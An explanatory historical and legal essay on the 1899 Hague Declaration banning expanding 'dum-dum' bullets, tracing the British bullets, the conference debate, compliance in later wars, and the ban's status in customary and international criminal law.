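# The 1899 Hague ban on expanding bullets as a durable weapons restriction

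## Why did Britain adopt expanding bullets, and why did the 1899 conference ban them?

An expanding bullet flattens or mushrooms when it enters the body, usually because its tip is soft or hollow. On 29 July 1899 the first Hague Peace Conference, a meeting of 26 governments invited by Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, produced a short treaty in which the signatories agreed not to use such bullets in wars among themselves. Lawyers cite it as Hague Declaration IV,3, or simply the Declaration. Britain and the United States voted against it. It provided for no inspectors or penalties, yet most armies still issue rifle ammunition that does not expand easily. The Declaration is therefore a common example in arguments over whether states can permanently give up a useful weapon, including recent ones about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision.

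The bullets that provoked the ban were British. Newspapers called them dum-dums, after the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that made the first military version. Strictly, the name refers only to that .303-inch rifle bullet, but people soon used it for any expanding bullet.

### How the bullets wound

For most of the nineteenth century, infantry fired wide, heavy bullets of bare lead. *When is a bullet too deadly to use?* (Abbenhuis, 2026) dates a new era of gun violence to the 1850s, when one such design, the Minié bullet, arrived. The soft lead spread on impact, making an already wide bullet wider, so it left a broad wound and lost much of its energy in the first person it hit. Britain's last large-bore service rifle, the .45-inch Martini-Henry, fired bullets of this kind.

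Smokeless powder changed bullet design in the 1880s and 1890s. It could drive a narrower bullet much faster, but at such speeds a bare lead bullet loses its shape in the grooves of the barrel. Manufacturers therefore enclosed the lead core in a hard metal casing, the full metal jacket. The British version was the .303-inch bullet of the Lee-Metford rifle. According to *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026), such a bullet travels point first through tissue for a variable distance before turning side-on. If it leaves the body before it turns, it keeps most of its energy and the wound is narrow.

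An expanding bullet undoes part of what the jacket achieves. Its tip flattens and broadens soon after entry, so the bullet transfers its energy to the body early in its path. Frontal area grows with the square of the diameter, so a .45-inch bullet has about 2.2 times the frontal area of a .303-inch one. A .303 bullet that expands by half its width has roughly the same frontal area as the old Martini-Henry round.

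Surgeons of the time described how wounds from expanding bullets differed from those made by ordinary small-bore bullets. Chas cites Cuthbert Wallace, who wrote in 1901 that a typical small-bore bullet made a round hole slightly smaller than itself. The entry wound of an expanding bullet looked ordinary too, but a surgeon probing it with a finger often found a larger, ragged cavity behind it, with the ends of broken bone sticking into it. Another surgeon, W. F. Stevenson, reported pieces of the bullet's core and strips of its jacket scattered through the flesh, where they caused complications later.

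Other doctors thought the jacket mattered less. Alexander Ogston, a surgeon who defended the British bullet, held that speed and weight caused most of the damage and that every modern rifle produced terrible wounds. Armed Forces Journal's *Today in AFJ History* reprints an 1899 article in which Ogston calls the word "humane" out of place for any of them. Clinton Dent added in 1900 that any high-velocity bullet could, in some circumstances, have an "explosive" effect. A jacketed bullet that turns over early, or hits bone at short range, can do as much harm as one that expands. Expansion makes severe wounds more likely and more regular. This is a difference of degree, and delegates at The Hague later had to decide where to draw the legal line.

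### "Humanitarian" bullets and the men who had to rely on them

When the small jacketed bullets first appeared, some people praised them as "humanitarian" because they made smaller and cleaner wounds than the older "man-stopping" calibres (Abbenhuis, 2026, *Bullets That Do Not Kill*). Probably no one designed them for that reason. Frédéric Ferrière, a doctor who had himself used the phrase "humanitarian bullet", questioned whether humanity had played any part in their development.

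British troops on the north-western frontier of India drew the opposite lesson from the same clean wounds. They wanted stopping power, a bullet's capacity to immediately halt the person it hits, and believed the .303 lacked it. A writer named Crossman, whom Chas quotes, recalled in 1915 that hill fighters had killed several British soldiers after taking hits that should have finished them, and that the new bullet "seemed merely to exasperate them". British newspapers carried the same complaint as early as 1895.

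These were anecdotes from men who were likely to remember the enemy who kept running and forget the many who fell. The mechanism behind them is still plausible, because a bullet that passes straight through muscle may not disable a person for some minutes.

The arsenal at Dum Dum responded with a small change to the existing round. Writers still disagree about what the change was, and many treat "dum-dum" and "hollow-point" as the same thing. According to the official description by General Sir John Ardagh, the British delegate at The Hague, the jacket left a small end of the lead core uncovered. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that a member of Parliament asked in June 1899 whether the bullet did not simply have "a leaden nose and a nickel base". The Dum Dum round was therefore soft-nosed. The hollow-nosed bullets were a separate family, the Mark III, Mark IV and Mark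 V, which the Woolwich factory in London developed for the same rifle. An article on the "new English projectile" in an 1899 Red Cross bulletin compared it with bullets that had no hollow and found that it broke bones severely at distances of up to 600 metres.

The Woolwich bullets mattered more to other governments than the Indian one did. According to Hansard, George Wyndham, the Under-Secretary of State for War, told the Commons on 11 July 1899 that the Mark IV had been the service bullet of the whole British Army since February 1898, so it was not a special issue for frontier wars. A day earlier, Wyndham had confirmed that Woolwich was still making it and that a supply had gone to South Africa, where war with the Boers was close. Hansard records that one member answered "Hear, hear" and another "Shame!"

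British forces used expanding bullets on the Indian frontier and in the Sudan campaign of 1898, which destroyed the Mahdist army at Omdurman that September. Reports of the wounds they caused in Sudan reached European newspapers in the months before the conference.

### What the law already held, and what the Declaration added

The principle behind the 1899 ban came from an earlier treaty, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of mostly European states gave up projectiles weighing under 400 grams that exploded or carried inflammable material. The states reasoned that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve it. A weapon that "uselessly" aggravates the sufferings of men already disabled, or makes their death inevitable, would therefore go beyond that aim and violate the laws of humanity.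 Lawyers now use the terms "unnecessary suffering" and "superfluous injury" for harm beyond what is needed to put a combatant out of action.

The British bullet contained no explosive, so the 1868 ban did not cover it, but its critics often spoke as though it exploded. The Dutch delegate at The Hague, General den Beer Poortugael, described a bullet that exploded within the body. British army doctors replied that they had examined dum-dum wounds in India and found no explosive effect. The disagreement was partly over the word "explosive", because the wounds could look as though something had burst even though nothing had.

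The 1899 text closed this gap. Its preamble invokes the sentiments of the 1868 declaration, and in its one operative sentence the parties promise not to use "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body". The *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily in the Human Body* gives two examples: a bullet with a hard envelope "which does not entirely cover the core", and one whose envelope is "pierced with incisions". The general phrase describes how a bullet behaves in a body, while the examples describe its construction, which an officer can check by looking at a cartridge. Coupland and Loye, in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets*, therefore classify the declaration as a prohibition based on technical specifications.

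Under a reciprocity clause, the ban binds the parties only in a war between two or more of them, and it lapses as soon as a state outside the treaty joins either side. Even if Britain had signed on the first day, the ban would not have prohibited a British column from using expanding bullets against Afghan hillmen or Sudanese Mahdists.

### The debate at The Hague

Russia had called the conference and written its programme, which did not include bullets. *The Two Hague Conferences* (Hull, 1908), which follows the official minutes, shows that two small neutral states raised the subject. When a subcommission reached new weapons, Colonel Künzli of Switzerland asked whether it should also prohibit projectiles that aggravate wounds, and named the dum-dum. Den Beer Poortugael then announced that the Dutch government had instructed him to demand a formal ban. He argued that it was enough to put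 soldiers out of service for a time without mutilating them. Ardagh answered that there had been a mistake, and that the dum-dum was an ordinary projectile.

The chairman asked for a concrete text. Künzli offered one that covered both perforated jackets and hollow or lead-filled interiors. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia offered another, which became the Declaration after General Mounier of France amended it. Sixteen of the twenty delegations present accepted the amended text without debate. At the next meeting it won nineteen votes to one, with Britain opposed. Austria-Hungary abstained because it had just proposed a more general formula.

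Much of the scientific case for the ban came from Paul von Bruns, a professor of surgery at Tübingen, who had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and published the results. Friedrich von Esmarch, an eminent surgeon at Kiel, cited the results in an appeal to the delegates. British critics objected that von Bruns had never tested the British bullet. He had used German-made soft-nosed Mauser bullets, which Ogston thought too unlike the dum-dum to support any conclusion about it. British writers likened them to the "half-naked" bullets of big-game hunters in East Africa, which exposed far more lead than the dum-dum's small tip. The Spectator of 24 June 1899 called the experiments "entirely misleading".

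This was a sound criticism of the tests. A bullet with more bare lead will generally expand sooner and break up more, so von Bruns's tests on carcasses probably overstated the dum-dum's effects. But the two bullets worked on the same principle, and Ardagh himself granted that the uncovered core changed the shape of the point and delivered a greater shock. Britain could also have settled the matter by publishing its own, better evidence. In the answer of 11 July, Wyndham said that the War Office had run experiments before adopting the Mark IV and had not lost sight of "the humanitarian aspect", but he refused to publish them because they were confidential.

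Ardagh argued for the bullet twice, in very different tones. In the subcommission he asked for freedom to use effective projectiles against "savage" peoples. He said that a European soldier hit by a small bullet goes to the ambulance, but the "savage" keeps coming and cuts off your head before you can explain to him that he is violating the decisions of the Hague Conference. Arthur Raffalovich of Russia said the distinction was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age, because "both the savage and the civilized enemy are men" and deserve the same treatment. The chairman, Auguste Beernaert of Belgium, said he thought the whole subcommission agreed with Raffalovich.

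Ardagh read a more careful address to the full commission. He accepted the principle of 1868 entirely and objected only to a rule about "technical details of construction", which might rule out some future bullet that stopped a man at once without needless suffering. He also offered evidence that the jacketed bullet failed to stop men. In one of Britain's small wars in India, he said, a man with five bullet wounds had walked a considerable distance to an English hospital. After Omdurman, most of the wounded Mahdists who had escaped had been hit by small British bullets, while the Egyptian army's larger bullets had been enough to disable men.

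Neither example fully supports Ardagh's argument. The man in India was on his way to have his wounds dressed, which Ardagh had claimed only a European soldier would do. At Omdurman, it is unclear which bullet the British infantry fired. By Wyndham's account, the expanding Mark IV had been the army's service bullet for about seven months when the battle took place. If the infantry used it that day, the men who got away had survived an expanding bullet, which counts against the claim that expansion cured the fault. The example stands only if the infantry still had the old jacketed round, and Ardagh did not tell the commission which they used.

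Captain William Crozier, an American ordnance officer, tried to save the British position by proposing a rule based on a bullet's effect rather than its construction. His text would have forbidden bullets that inflict "uselessly cruel wounds", including explosive bullets, and in general any bullet that goes beyond what is needed to put a man out of action at once. He gave three reasons in the plenary session. First, a bullet might expand so regularly that it merely took the form of a larger-calibre bullet, and armies might need such bullets if rifle calibres shrank further. Second, a ban on expansion alone might lead designers to something crueller that the text did not cover. Third, the conference was implicitly condemning a bullet used by a civilised army without hearing any evidence against it.

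The first reason was physically reasonable, given the frontal areas of the .303 and Martini-Henry bullets, and so was the second. By 1914 Stevenson was writing that Germany's new pointed bullet, which was fully jacketed and therefore not covered by the Declaration, tended to tumble inside the body at the slightest resistance, with grievous results.

Delegates opposed Crozier's wording because they found it vague, even vaguer than the St Petersburg text of thirty years earlier. Their objection also had merit, because every government believes its own ammunition does no more harm than necessary, as Ardagh had just said of the dum-dum. Britain could have signed Crozier's version and kept issuing the Mark IV.

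The commission adopted the Gilinsky text by twenty votes to two, with Portugal abstaining. In plenary session the Americans asked for a vote on Crozier's text first, as an amendment. Opponents replied that it was a new proposal and should be voted on only after the original. The conference agreed with them by seventeen votes to eight and then passed the Gilinsky text, so Crozier's never came to a vote on its merits. The final vote was twenty-two to two, with Britain and the United States against, Portugal again abstaining and Luxembourg absent. Accounts that set the two English-speaking powers against everyone else omit Portugal's abstention and the eight delegations that were willing to take the American text first, at least five of which then voted for the ban. Britain acceded in August 1907, as the UK Government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*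 (1907) records, and the United States has never joined.

Britain's vote is odd because Ardagh's argument was about colonial war, which the reciprocity clause already exempted, as Small Arms Defense Journal points out. Britain could have signed and kept the bullet for the frontier. But if its general-issue cartridge expanded, the army would have needed a second type for European enemies. Two British defenders of the bullet, J. B. Hamilton and Arthur Barker, called the idea of arming troops differently against "savage races" a *reductio ad absurdum*. The dispute makes more sense as one about the Mark IV and Britain's freedom to choose its standard ammunition than as one about the Afghan frontier.

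### Humanity, interest and the press

Historians disagree about why so many governments supported the ban. Scott Keefer, whose 2006 article Chas draws on, stresses strategic interest. Germany and Austria-Hungary had acquired quick-firing artillery, and Russia could not easily afford to match it. The Russian war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, suggested a deal with Austria-Hungary to postpone the expense, and the plan grew into a general conference because a direct request looked politically awkward. Expanding bullets were another advanced weapon that a poorer empire would have had to buy.

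Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth argue in *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers* (2022) that the prohibition was largely the product of a media spectacle about the ghastly wounds the bullets caused in British colonial wars. Abbenhuis's later chapter adds that newspapers printed graphic reproductions of those wounds, and that the British government tried to justify the bullets as necessary against non-European enemies.

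Race also shaped the case against the bullets. In his appeal, Esmarch conceded that they were perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians" and warned only of their use in European wars. Raffalovich took a nobler position in his reply to Ardagh, but the treaty his own delegation drafted protected only the soldiers of states that signed it, and the Mahdists were not represented at The Hague.

Chas finds that ethics and interest were both at work, and the minutes support this better than either explanation alone. The artillery budgets Keefer describes explain why the conference took place, but they say less about the bullet ban, which was absent from the Russian programme and came from Switzerland and the Netherlands. Newspaper coverage explains why delegates focused on this bullet when heavier shells, machine guns and sea mines were killing more efficiently and went largely unregulated,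 though it explains the lopsided vote less well.

Few armies besides Britain's used expanding bullets in combat, so the ban was easy to support. Most of the twenty-two governments that voted for it had none in stock to give up. They also got a humanitarian success to take home, at the expense of a rival whose colonial wars were unpopular on the Continent.

The delegates were less willing to accept a limit that would have burdened every state. Den Beer Poortugael also proposed that states keep their existing type of infantry rifle for five years, with only minor improvements. Ardagh objected that a government could secretly build a new rifle in its own arsenals and hand it out when war began. The Russians answered that good faith and public opinion would be control enough. Ten delegations voted for the proposal, three voted against and eight abstained. When it reached the full commission,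 five of the abstainers, including the United States and France, voted against it, and the conference left the question to further study. Yet the delegates had accepted good faith with little difficulty for expanding bullets, though a secret stock of them would have been at least as easy to hide as a new rifle.

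## Have armies kept to the ban in wars between states?

The Declaration did not assign anyone to inspect ammunition, so historians have to judge compliance from evidence that varies widely in reliability. The most reliable evidence is ammunition that a government made and issued, because it leaves behind orders, contracts and spent cases. Bullets that soldiers altered on their own initiative are better evidence of discipline than of government policy. An enemy's accusation is the least reliable, because doctors often cannot tell what kind of bullet caused a bad wound, and a government at war benefits from making the accusation whether or not it is true.

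Bullets altered on a commander's orders count as issued ones, because the alteration is army policy. According to a history of the dum-dum by the South African Military History Society, General Gatacre supplied 400 files in the Sudan in 1898, before the ban, and had 2,800 men remove the tips of ordinary jacketed bullets at a rate of 80,000 rounds a day. A private who files down his own bullets may be making the same alteration without his superiors' knowledge.

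### How Britain came to comply

In July 1899 the British garrison in South Africa still held the hollow-nosed Mark IV. According to Andrew's history of the .303 cartridge, *Over a century of service*, the government told its commander there that month to issue only the older, fully jacketed Mark II if the troops mobilised. After war with the Boers began in October, the government ordered all hollow-nosed ammunition back to England.

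Wyndham, the War Office minister, confirmed the change in the Commons the following March. In Hansard (1900) he says that the army had recalled the garrison's Mark IV and that "it has never been used in this campaign". An Irish member, John Dillon, asked whether the troops had held many millions of the bullets. Wyndham replied that the bullets had gone into the magazines, and that he did not know whether anyone had shipped them home.

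"Never" was too strong, because the South African Military History Society reports proof that British soldiers fired some Mark IV cartridges when the Boers attacked an armoured train. Andrew adds that battlefield finds include Mark IV rounds from the British side and soft-nosed rounds from the Boer side. The Boers sometimes loaded sporting ammunition into their Mausers or cut the tips of their issued bullets. Both sides seem to have been using leftover stock and improvising. Neither broke the treaty, since Britain had not joined it and the Transvaal had not taken part in the conference.

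The Boers captured cases marked "Dum-Dum" at Dundee, but a war correspondent explained that the label named the Indian factory, which made several kinds of ammunition, and that these cases held regulation cartridges. The blog *the developing politics of dying* (2013) reprints his dispatch.

Britain recalled the Mark IV for a technical reason as well as a diplomatic one. The heat and pressure of firing softened its lead core, which sometimes squirted out through the hollow nose and left the jacket stuck in the barrel. The next shot could then burst the rifle. The South African Military History Society gives this fault as the reason for the recall.

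That defect cannot be the whole reason, because Woolwich soon fixed it. The Mark V had the same hollow nose but a core hardened with antimony, and the army approved it about a week after the war began. Senior officers asked for it in South Africa, but the authorities refused, and Britain fought the Boers with the Mark II even though no treaty obliged it to avoid expanding bullets.

The British army did not show Africans the same restraint. It declared the Mark V obsolete in January 1903 but started making it again later that year, after Somali fighters nearly wiped out a British detachment at Gumburu. How much of it the troops fired in Somaliland is unknown. In 1906 colonial forces used it against the Zulu in the Bambatha rebellion, which the South African Military History Society calls its last official use. Andrew and the Society both conclude that the authorities found these bullets acceptable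 against "savages" but not against white opponents.

Writers give different dates for Britain's withdrawal of expanding bullets because they are dating different events. The army stopped issuing them for the war against the Boers in 1899. General manufacture of the dum-dum in India ended in 1902, and by June 1904 the remaining stock was for practice only, the Secretary of State for India told Parliament (Hansard, 1904). The fully jacketed Mark VI became the standard round in January 1904. In *Expanding Bullets* (1914-1918-online, 2015), Paul Cornish of the Imperial War Museums places the withdrawal after the second Hague conference of 1907. That is several years too late for the standard rifle cartridge but roughly right for the end of colonial use.

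Britain had dropped all plans to use expanding bullets in combat, Chas writes, before it legally committed to the ban. On 30 August 1907, during the second Hague conference, the British minister at The Hague notified the Dutch government that Britain was joining. Its military delegates still advised joining only if everyone else accepted the ban, because they feared meeting an enemy whose bullets had more stopping power. That condition was nearly met. The list of parties that the UK Government printed with its accession shows that Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy had joined in September 1900 and Japan a month later. Portugal acceded the day before Britain, and once Britain joined, the United States was the only state from the 1899 conference still outside the ban.

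### Charges and evidence in the First World War

The war of 1914 was the first real test of the ban, because the main European belligerents were all parties to it. Accusations began within weeks. German newspapers accused the French and Belgian civilian snipers of using dum-dums, on grounds that Cornish calls flimsy. The snipers were largely a myth. Kaiser Wilhelm II raised the matter in a telegram to President Woodrow Wilson. According to the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*, a German postcard that appeared in many versions presented bombardment with 42-centimetre shells as the proper answer to dum-dums.

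One German complaint was well founded. Britain had issued a revolver cartridge, the .455 Mark IV, with a flat-nosed bullet of bare lead that soldiers called a "man-stopper". After an official protest, the army hurriedly withdrew it from front-line service but kept other unjacketed .455 rounds that were also likely to expand. This is the clearest case of one party to the Declaration issuing a forbidden type of bullet in a war against another, though it involved a sidearm that few soldiers carried.

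A second complaint, about the standard British rifle bullet, the pointed .303 Mark VII, was wrong. German writers claimed that Britain had designed the nose to snap off, and that the magazine cut-off, a fitting on the Lee-Enfield rifle, was the tool for doing it. Soldiers believed this, and one of them, Ernst Pauleit, wrote in his diary that English rifles carried a special device for making dum-dums in an instant, and that nobody could prove it. Cornish finds no substance in the charge. Andrew broke off a tip in a hole in the rifle's action, which shows that a soldier could have done it but not that the army intended it.

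Some soldiers did alter their ammunition by filing or notching the tips, or by pulling the bullet out and putting it back in the case backwards. Cornish describes this as occasional and often pointless, since it made the shot less accurate, could damage the barrel and did not reliably cause a worse wound. The University of Stuttgart's account gives the practice more weight, citing severe wounds and recovered fragments, but also reports general agreement that no belligerent used dum-dums systematically by order.

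The Allies' main accusation fell under the treaty of 1868. Austria-Hungary issued an 8-millimetre bullet with a small explosive charge whose flash was meant to help troops find the range. The criminologist Rudolphe Archibald Reiss published photographs to support claims that Austro-Hungarian soldiers had fired these bullets at people in Serbia. Cornish finds this evidence more convincing than the newspaper reports, but questions how widespread or official the practice was.

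The evidence hardest to reconcile with the ban is the use of old lead bullets, which nobody treated as a breach. The Turks, Russians and Italians, and the Germans in Africa, were short of modern rifles and brought out black-powder weapons that fired bare lead. Those bullets expanded on impact and, in Cornish's judgement, could wound worse than any pistol bullet. The belligerents nonetheless accepted that the Hague rules did not outlaw them, although the text forbids bullets which "flatten easily in the human body". In practice, governments read the ban as covering only modern bullets with an exposed or weakened tip.

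### Pointed bullets and the wounds they made

While Britain was giving up expanding bullets, several major armies were adopting pointed rifle bullets because they flew better. France did so in 1899, Germany in 1905, Russia in 1908 and Britain in 1910–11. Britain's pointed Mark VII weighed 174 grains, against 212 for the round-nosed Mark VI, and left the muzzle at 2,440 feet per second instead of 2,000, so it flew flatter and was easier to aim at long range.

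The new shape also changed how the bullet behaved in the body. A pointed bullet carries most of its weight towards the base, so without the spin from the rifled barrel it would turn and fly tail first. That spin keeps it steady in air, but flesh is hundreds of times denser, and there the bullet soon begins to turn over, or tumble. While side-on, it drives its whole length through the tissue instead of its point, gives up its energy quickly and may break apart. Cornish judges the damage arguably worse than a dum-dum's. The Mark VII was especially prone to tumbling because the front of its core was aluminium, or later pressed cardboard, which moved the weight still further back.

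Whether Britain wanted this effect is disputed. The light tip's official purpose was to save weight and improve balance, and Cornish writes that few people in 1914 knew what pointed bullets could do. But the army was still interested in wounding power. The South African Military History Society reports that the army had thinned the Mark VI's jacket in the hope that it would rupture in the body, though this achieved little. Andrew describes the Mark VI as a stopgap until Britain had a more effective round that complied with the Hague rules. In experiments on freshly killed sheep and horses in 1911, the Mark VII tumbled in 63 per cent of wounds. Those tests came after the bullet's adoption, so they cannot prove that anyone designed it to tumble, but they did put the effect on record three years before the war.

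Tumbling also undermines most wartime accusations. A German surgeon who treated men hit by British rifle fire in 1914 saw "explosive" wounds and separated bullet cores, and suspected that British soldiers had broken off the bullets' tips. An intact Mark VII bullet could have produced both the wounds and the separated cores.

It also makes the humanitarian benefit of the ban hard to measure. Coupland and Loye concede that obeying the Declaration's strict wording does not always prevent the very large wounds it was apparently meant to prevent. The fair comparison is between the bullets armies used and the ones they might otherwise have used, which would probably have been pointed and soft-nosed. Such a bullet wounds badly in most hits at close range, whereas a jacketed one sometimes passes through before it turns. That happened in about a third of cases in the 1911 figures, and perhaps happens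 more often in people, since a horse's body gives a bullet more room to turn. The men hit in this way were probably better off for the ban, but many others were not, and nobody has a reliable count of either group.

### Allegations since 1918

Most later charges are of the weakest kind. Abbenhuis finds that people used "dum-dum" to denounce an enemy in the Second World War, as they had in the First. In 1991 Yugoslavia accused Slovenia, which was breaking away from it, of using "soft-nosed bullets" that caused "disproportionate and needless injury". The charge appears in HRVoices' *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, which reproduces a Red Cross study of the laws of war. The charge rests on Yugoslavia's word, and it is doubtful whether the conflict was between states.

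*War crimes committed by the Russian military in Ukraine*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), lists International Criminal Court warrants against senior Russians. The warrants concern the deportation of children, attacks on civilian objects and excessive harm to civilians, and none is for using expanding bullets. The lack of such a warrant is poor evidence of compliance with the ban, because prosecutors pursue the gravest crimes first and would give a soldier's choice of cartridge low priority.

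In a 2003 review of the ban's first century, Coupland and Loye wrote that states had widely adhered to it and that, to their knowledge, nobody had proven any of the alleged violations. They therefore thought it could be called an effective treaty. The .455 revolver round is the hardest case for them. It may not contradict their conclusion, because the Declaration forbids using such bullets, and issuing a cartridge does not prove that it hit anyone.

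An army can easily hide a stock of expanding bullets in peacetime, but not their general use in a war. Armies capture one another's rifle ammunition in large quantities, and anyone who picks up a cartridge can see a soft or hollow tip. Germany had identified the British revolver bullet soon after the war began. If a major army had issued expanding rifle bullets in either world war, it would almost certainly have left physical evidence. The lack of proof is therefore fairly strong evidence that major armies kept to the ban in their standard rifle ammunition. It is much weaker evidence about pistols, small units and bullets that soldiers altered themselves.

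Abbenhuis raises a different objection, that expanding ammunition became commonplace after 1899. In her account, hunters and police used it, most pistols fired it, and people called it a dum-dum mainly to condemn whoever had fired it. This does not contradict Coupland and Loye, who were asking whether states broke a treaty. But it does make the ban a smaller achievement, because the kind of bullet it kept out of military rifles in wars between states spread almost everywhere else.

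### Why armies held back

One explanation is that smokeless powder had already led armies to adopt jacketed bullets, so the ban required little further change. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, points out that a ban became possible only after that switch. The failure of an earlier proposal supports this. In 1874 Sweden proposed outlawing soft lead bullets, but most continental armies used them and replacing them would have cost too much. By 1899 those armies had paid for the change anyway.

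But a high-velocity bullet needs a jacket around its sides, where it grips the barrel, not over its nose. Hunters have fired soft-nosed bullets from high-velocity rifles ever since. Expanding bullets did cause trouble in military weapons. The Mark IV caused problems in the barrel, and Gatacre's filed bullets jammed in rapid fire at the battle of Atbara. The Mark V shows that engineers could solve at least some of these problems.

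Fear of retaliation fits part of the record. Members of Parliament worried in 1898 that other European armies would copy the British bullet, and the military delegates' demand for universal acceptance in 1907 followed the same logic. Britain also went on using expanding bullets against Somalis and Zulus, who could not easily reply in kind. Yet when some Boers fired soft-nosed rounds, Britain did not answer with the Mark V. In 1914 the German government publicly accused its enemies of using dum-dums, but it did not use the accusation as an excuse to issue its own. German commanders may have known that the charges were weak, so the German case does not rule out deterrence, but it does count against a simple rule of tit for tat.

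Legal obligation explains even less of this compliance. Under its reciprocity clause, the Declaration ceased to bind the belligerents when the United States, which was not a party, entered the war in April 1917. Armies were free to issue expanding bullets for the last nineteen months of the war, but none is known to have done so.

Stigma mattered most at the beginning. Chas notes that hardly any British newspaper defended the bullet during the Boer War, though many had before it, and that the *Daily Mail* praised the return to the older bullet. Ministers refused officers a weapon that Britain was legally free to use, at a time when foreign opinion was already hostile to the war. Public disgust, and the racial distinctions within it, explain that refusal better than any calculation about ballistics.

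Over the longer run, armies probably kept to the ban more because they gave up little military advantage by doing so. The South African Military History Society, drawing on Ogston's tests, reports that beyond about 400 yards expanding bullets wounded much like solid ones. It adds that British infantry fired the Mark IV at Omdurman, where the Mahdists never got within 800 yards of the British line, so the bullet probably made little difference there. European armies expected to fight at long range, and those that adopted pointed bullets got a flatter trajectory and could inflict severe wounds without breaking any rule.

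The history of gas warfare supports this explanation. The 1899 conference also banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas, in a declaration with the same reciprocity clause and no more enforcement. Germany joined both declarations on the same day in 1900, and Britain joined both on the same day in 1907. The public found gas at least as repugnant as the dum-dum, but gas seemed to offer a way to break through enemy trenches. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and within months both sides were using gas.

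## Who is bound today, and what may still be fired?

The Declaration's reciprocity clause has always excluded civil wars and wars in which a state outside the treaty took part. Most governments nevertheless treat the ban on expanding bullets as a general rule under customary international law. A custom forms when states generally follow a practice because they think the law requires it. The resulting rule binds every state except one that objected persistently while it was forming. According to *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, a state that has not ratified a treaty may need to look to custom for the rules that apply to it.

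### From treaty to custom

Armies have issued jacketed rifle ammunition for more than a century, even in wars where the Declaration had lapsed. It is harder to show that they did so out of a legal duty separate from the Declaration. A party may simply have been obeying it, and an army that sees no advantage in expanding bullets will not use them, whatever the law is.

Lawyers therefore look at what governments tell their soldiers. The British, Australian and Canadian military manuals all prohibit expanding bullets. The British manual bases its prohibition on the unnecessarily serious injuries they cause, and the Australian one lists them among weapons calculated or modified to cause unnecessary suffering. In 2003, Coupland and Loye wrote in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets* that the ban had become customary law.

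Two years later the International Committee of the Red Cross published a large study of the customary laws of war. Its Rule 77 repeats the core of the 1899 wording but leaves out the reciprocity clause. The editors, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, hold that state practice has established the rule for both international and internal conflicts (*Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*, online edition, 2012).

The US government criticised the study's method in 2007. Its lawyers accepted that manuals can indicate what a state believes, but said they cannot replace an assessment of what armed forces do in operations. They also thought the study gave too much weight to statements by private organisations and by the Red Cross itself. Armies' conduct in operations supports the rule against expanding rifle bullets fairly well, but the evidence about their motives is weaker. If armies kept to jacketed bullets mainly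 because they lost little by doing so, their conduct alone cannot establish a legal duty, and Rule 77 depends heavily on the manuals and on later treaties.

### The war crime and its mental element

The most important later treaty is the Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court. Article 8(2)(b)(xix) copies the 1899 wording almost exactly and makes it a war crime to use expanding bullets in an international armed conflict. At a 2010 meeting in Kampala, Uganda, the member states added the same crime for internal conflicts, but the court cannot apply that amendment to the nationals or territory of a member state that has not accepted it.

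A prosecutor has to prove more than that someone fired an expanding bullet. Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(xix) Employing prohibited bullets* sets out five elements for the original crime:

1. The conduct took place in an international armed conflict and was associated with it.
2. The accused knew of the facts that made it an armed conflict.
3. The accused used certain bullets.
4. Using those bullets violates the law of armed conflict because they expand or flatten easily in the body.
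5. The accused knew that, by their nature, the bullets would "uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect".

At Kampala the states went a little further, recording in the preamble to their resolution an understanding that the crime occurs only if the person uses the bullets *to* uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect. Read strictly, this replaces a test of knowledge with a test of purpose. An officer who issues hollow-point bullets so that they will not pass through a gunman into the next room knows that they make worse wounds, but does not choose them for that reason. The officer would have a good defence under the Kampala wording, and probably under the older one too, since the extra damage would not be useless.

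The mental element is better read as narrowing the crime while leaving the rule for states unchanged. Under the fourth element, the bullets are unlawful because they expand. The fifth, the mental element, adds a condition for punishing an individual. Criminal law often works this way, since a government can break a rule without any of its soldiers having a guilty mind. The United States disagrees, and reads the mental element as proof that expanding bullets are unlawful only when someone intends them to cause superfluous injury. The Kampala understanding gives this view some support, because the states that adopted it said it reflected customary law.

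### The American position

The current American view is in the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, first issued in June 2015. Its third and apparently latest update, in July 2023, mainly concerned how commanders decide whether a person or object is a lawful target.

According to the manual, the law of war prohibits bullets that expand or flatten easily only if they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury", the same test that applies to any other weapon. Just Security's *The DOD Law of War Manual Returns Hollow Point Bullets* gives the department's three reasons. First, the Declaration does not bind the United States, which never joined it. Second, the department's 2013 review with the State Department found that the Declaration does not reflect customary law. Third, expanding bullets are not inherently inhumane, as their wide use by police helps to show.

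The manual also offers a different explanation, that few armies use expanding bullets because of technical and military concerns such as safety and the risk of malfunction. If that is right, their restraint is not evidence of a legal rule. The British record only partly supports this explanation. The Mark IV was faulty, but ministers also held back the improved Mark V.

The department calls this the longstanding American position, and cites the objection Captain Crozier made at The Hague. But the record between 1899 and 2015 is less consistent. Army teaching material described the ban as customary law that the United States followed in practice. A Just Security contributor who trained at the army's law school recalls that military lawyers had long learned that hollow-point bullets were unlawful in combat. Before 2015 the department had taken no official position on using them in combat outside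 counterterrorism. A state can claim exemption from a customary rule as a persistent objector only if it has objected consistently. If Rule 77 is custom, the United States would have some difficulty claiming that exemption based on Crozier's speech and a review held 114 years later.

According to the Red Cross and Britain, the states settled in 1899 that an easily expanding bullet causes unnecessary suffering, so nobody has to prove it again for each new cartridge. The United States considers the question open for each one, and the government that wants the cartridge has to answer it first.

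The disagreement is narrower in practice. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017) notes that the United States had so far denied that the ban is a customary rule only to justify expanding bullets for handguns. In 2015 the US Army announced it would consider them for its next service pistol, the XM17.

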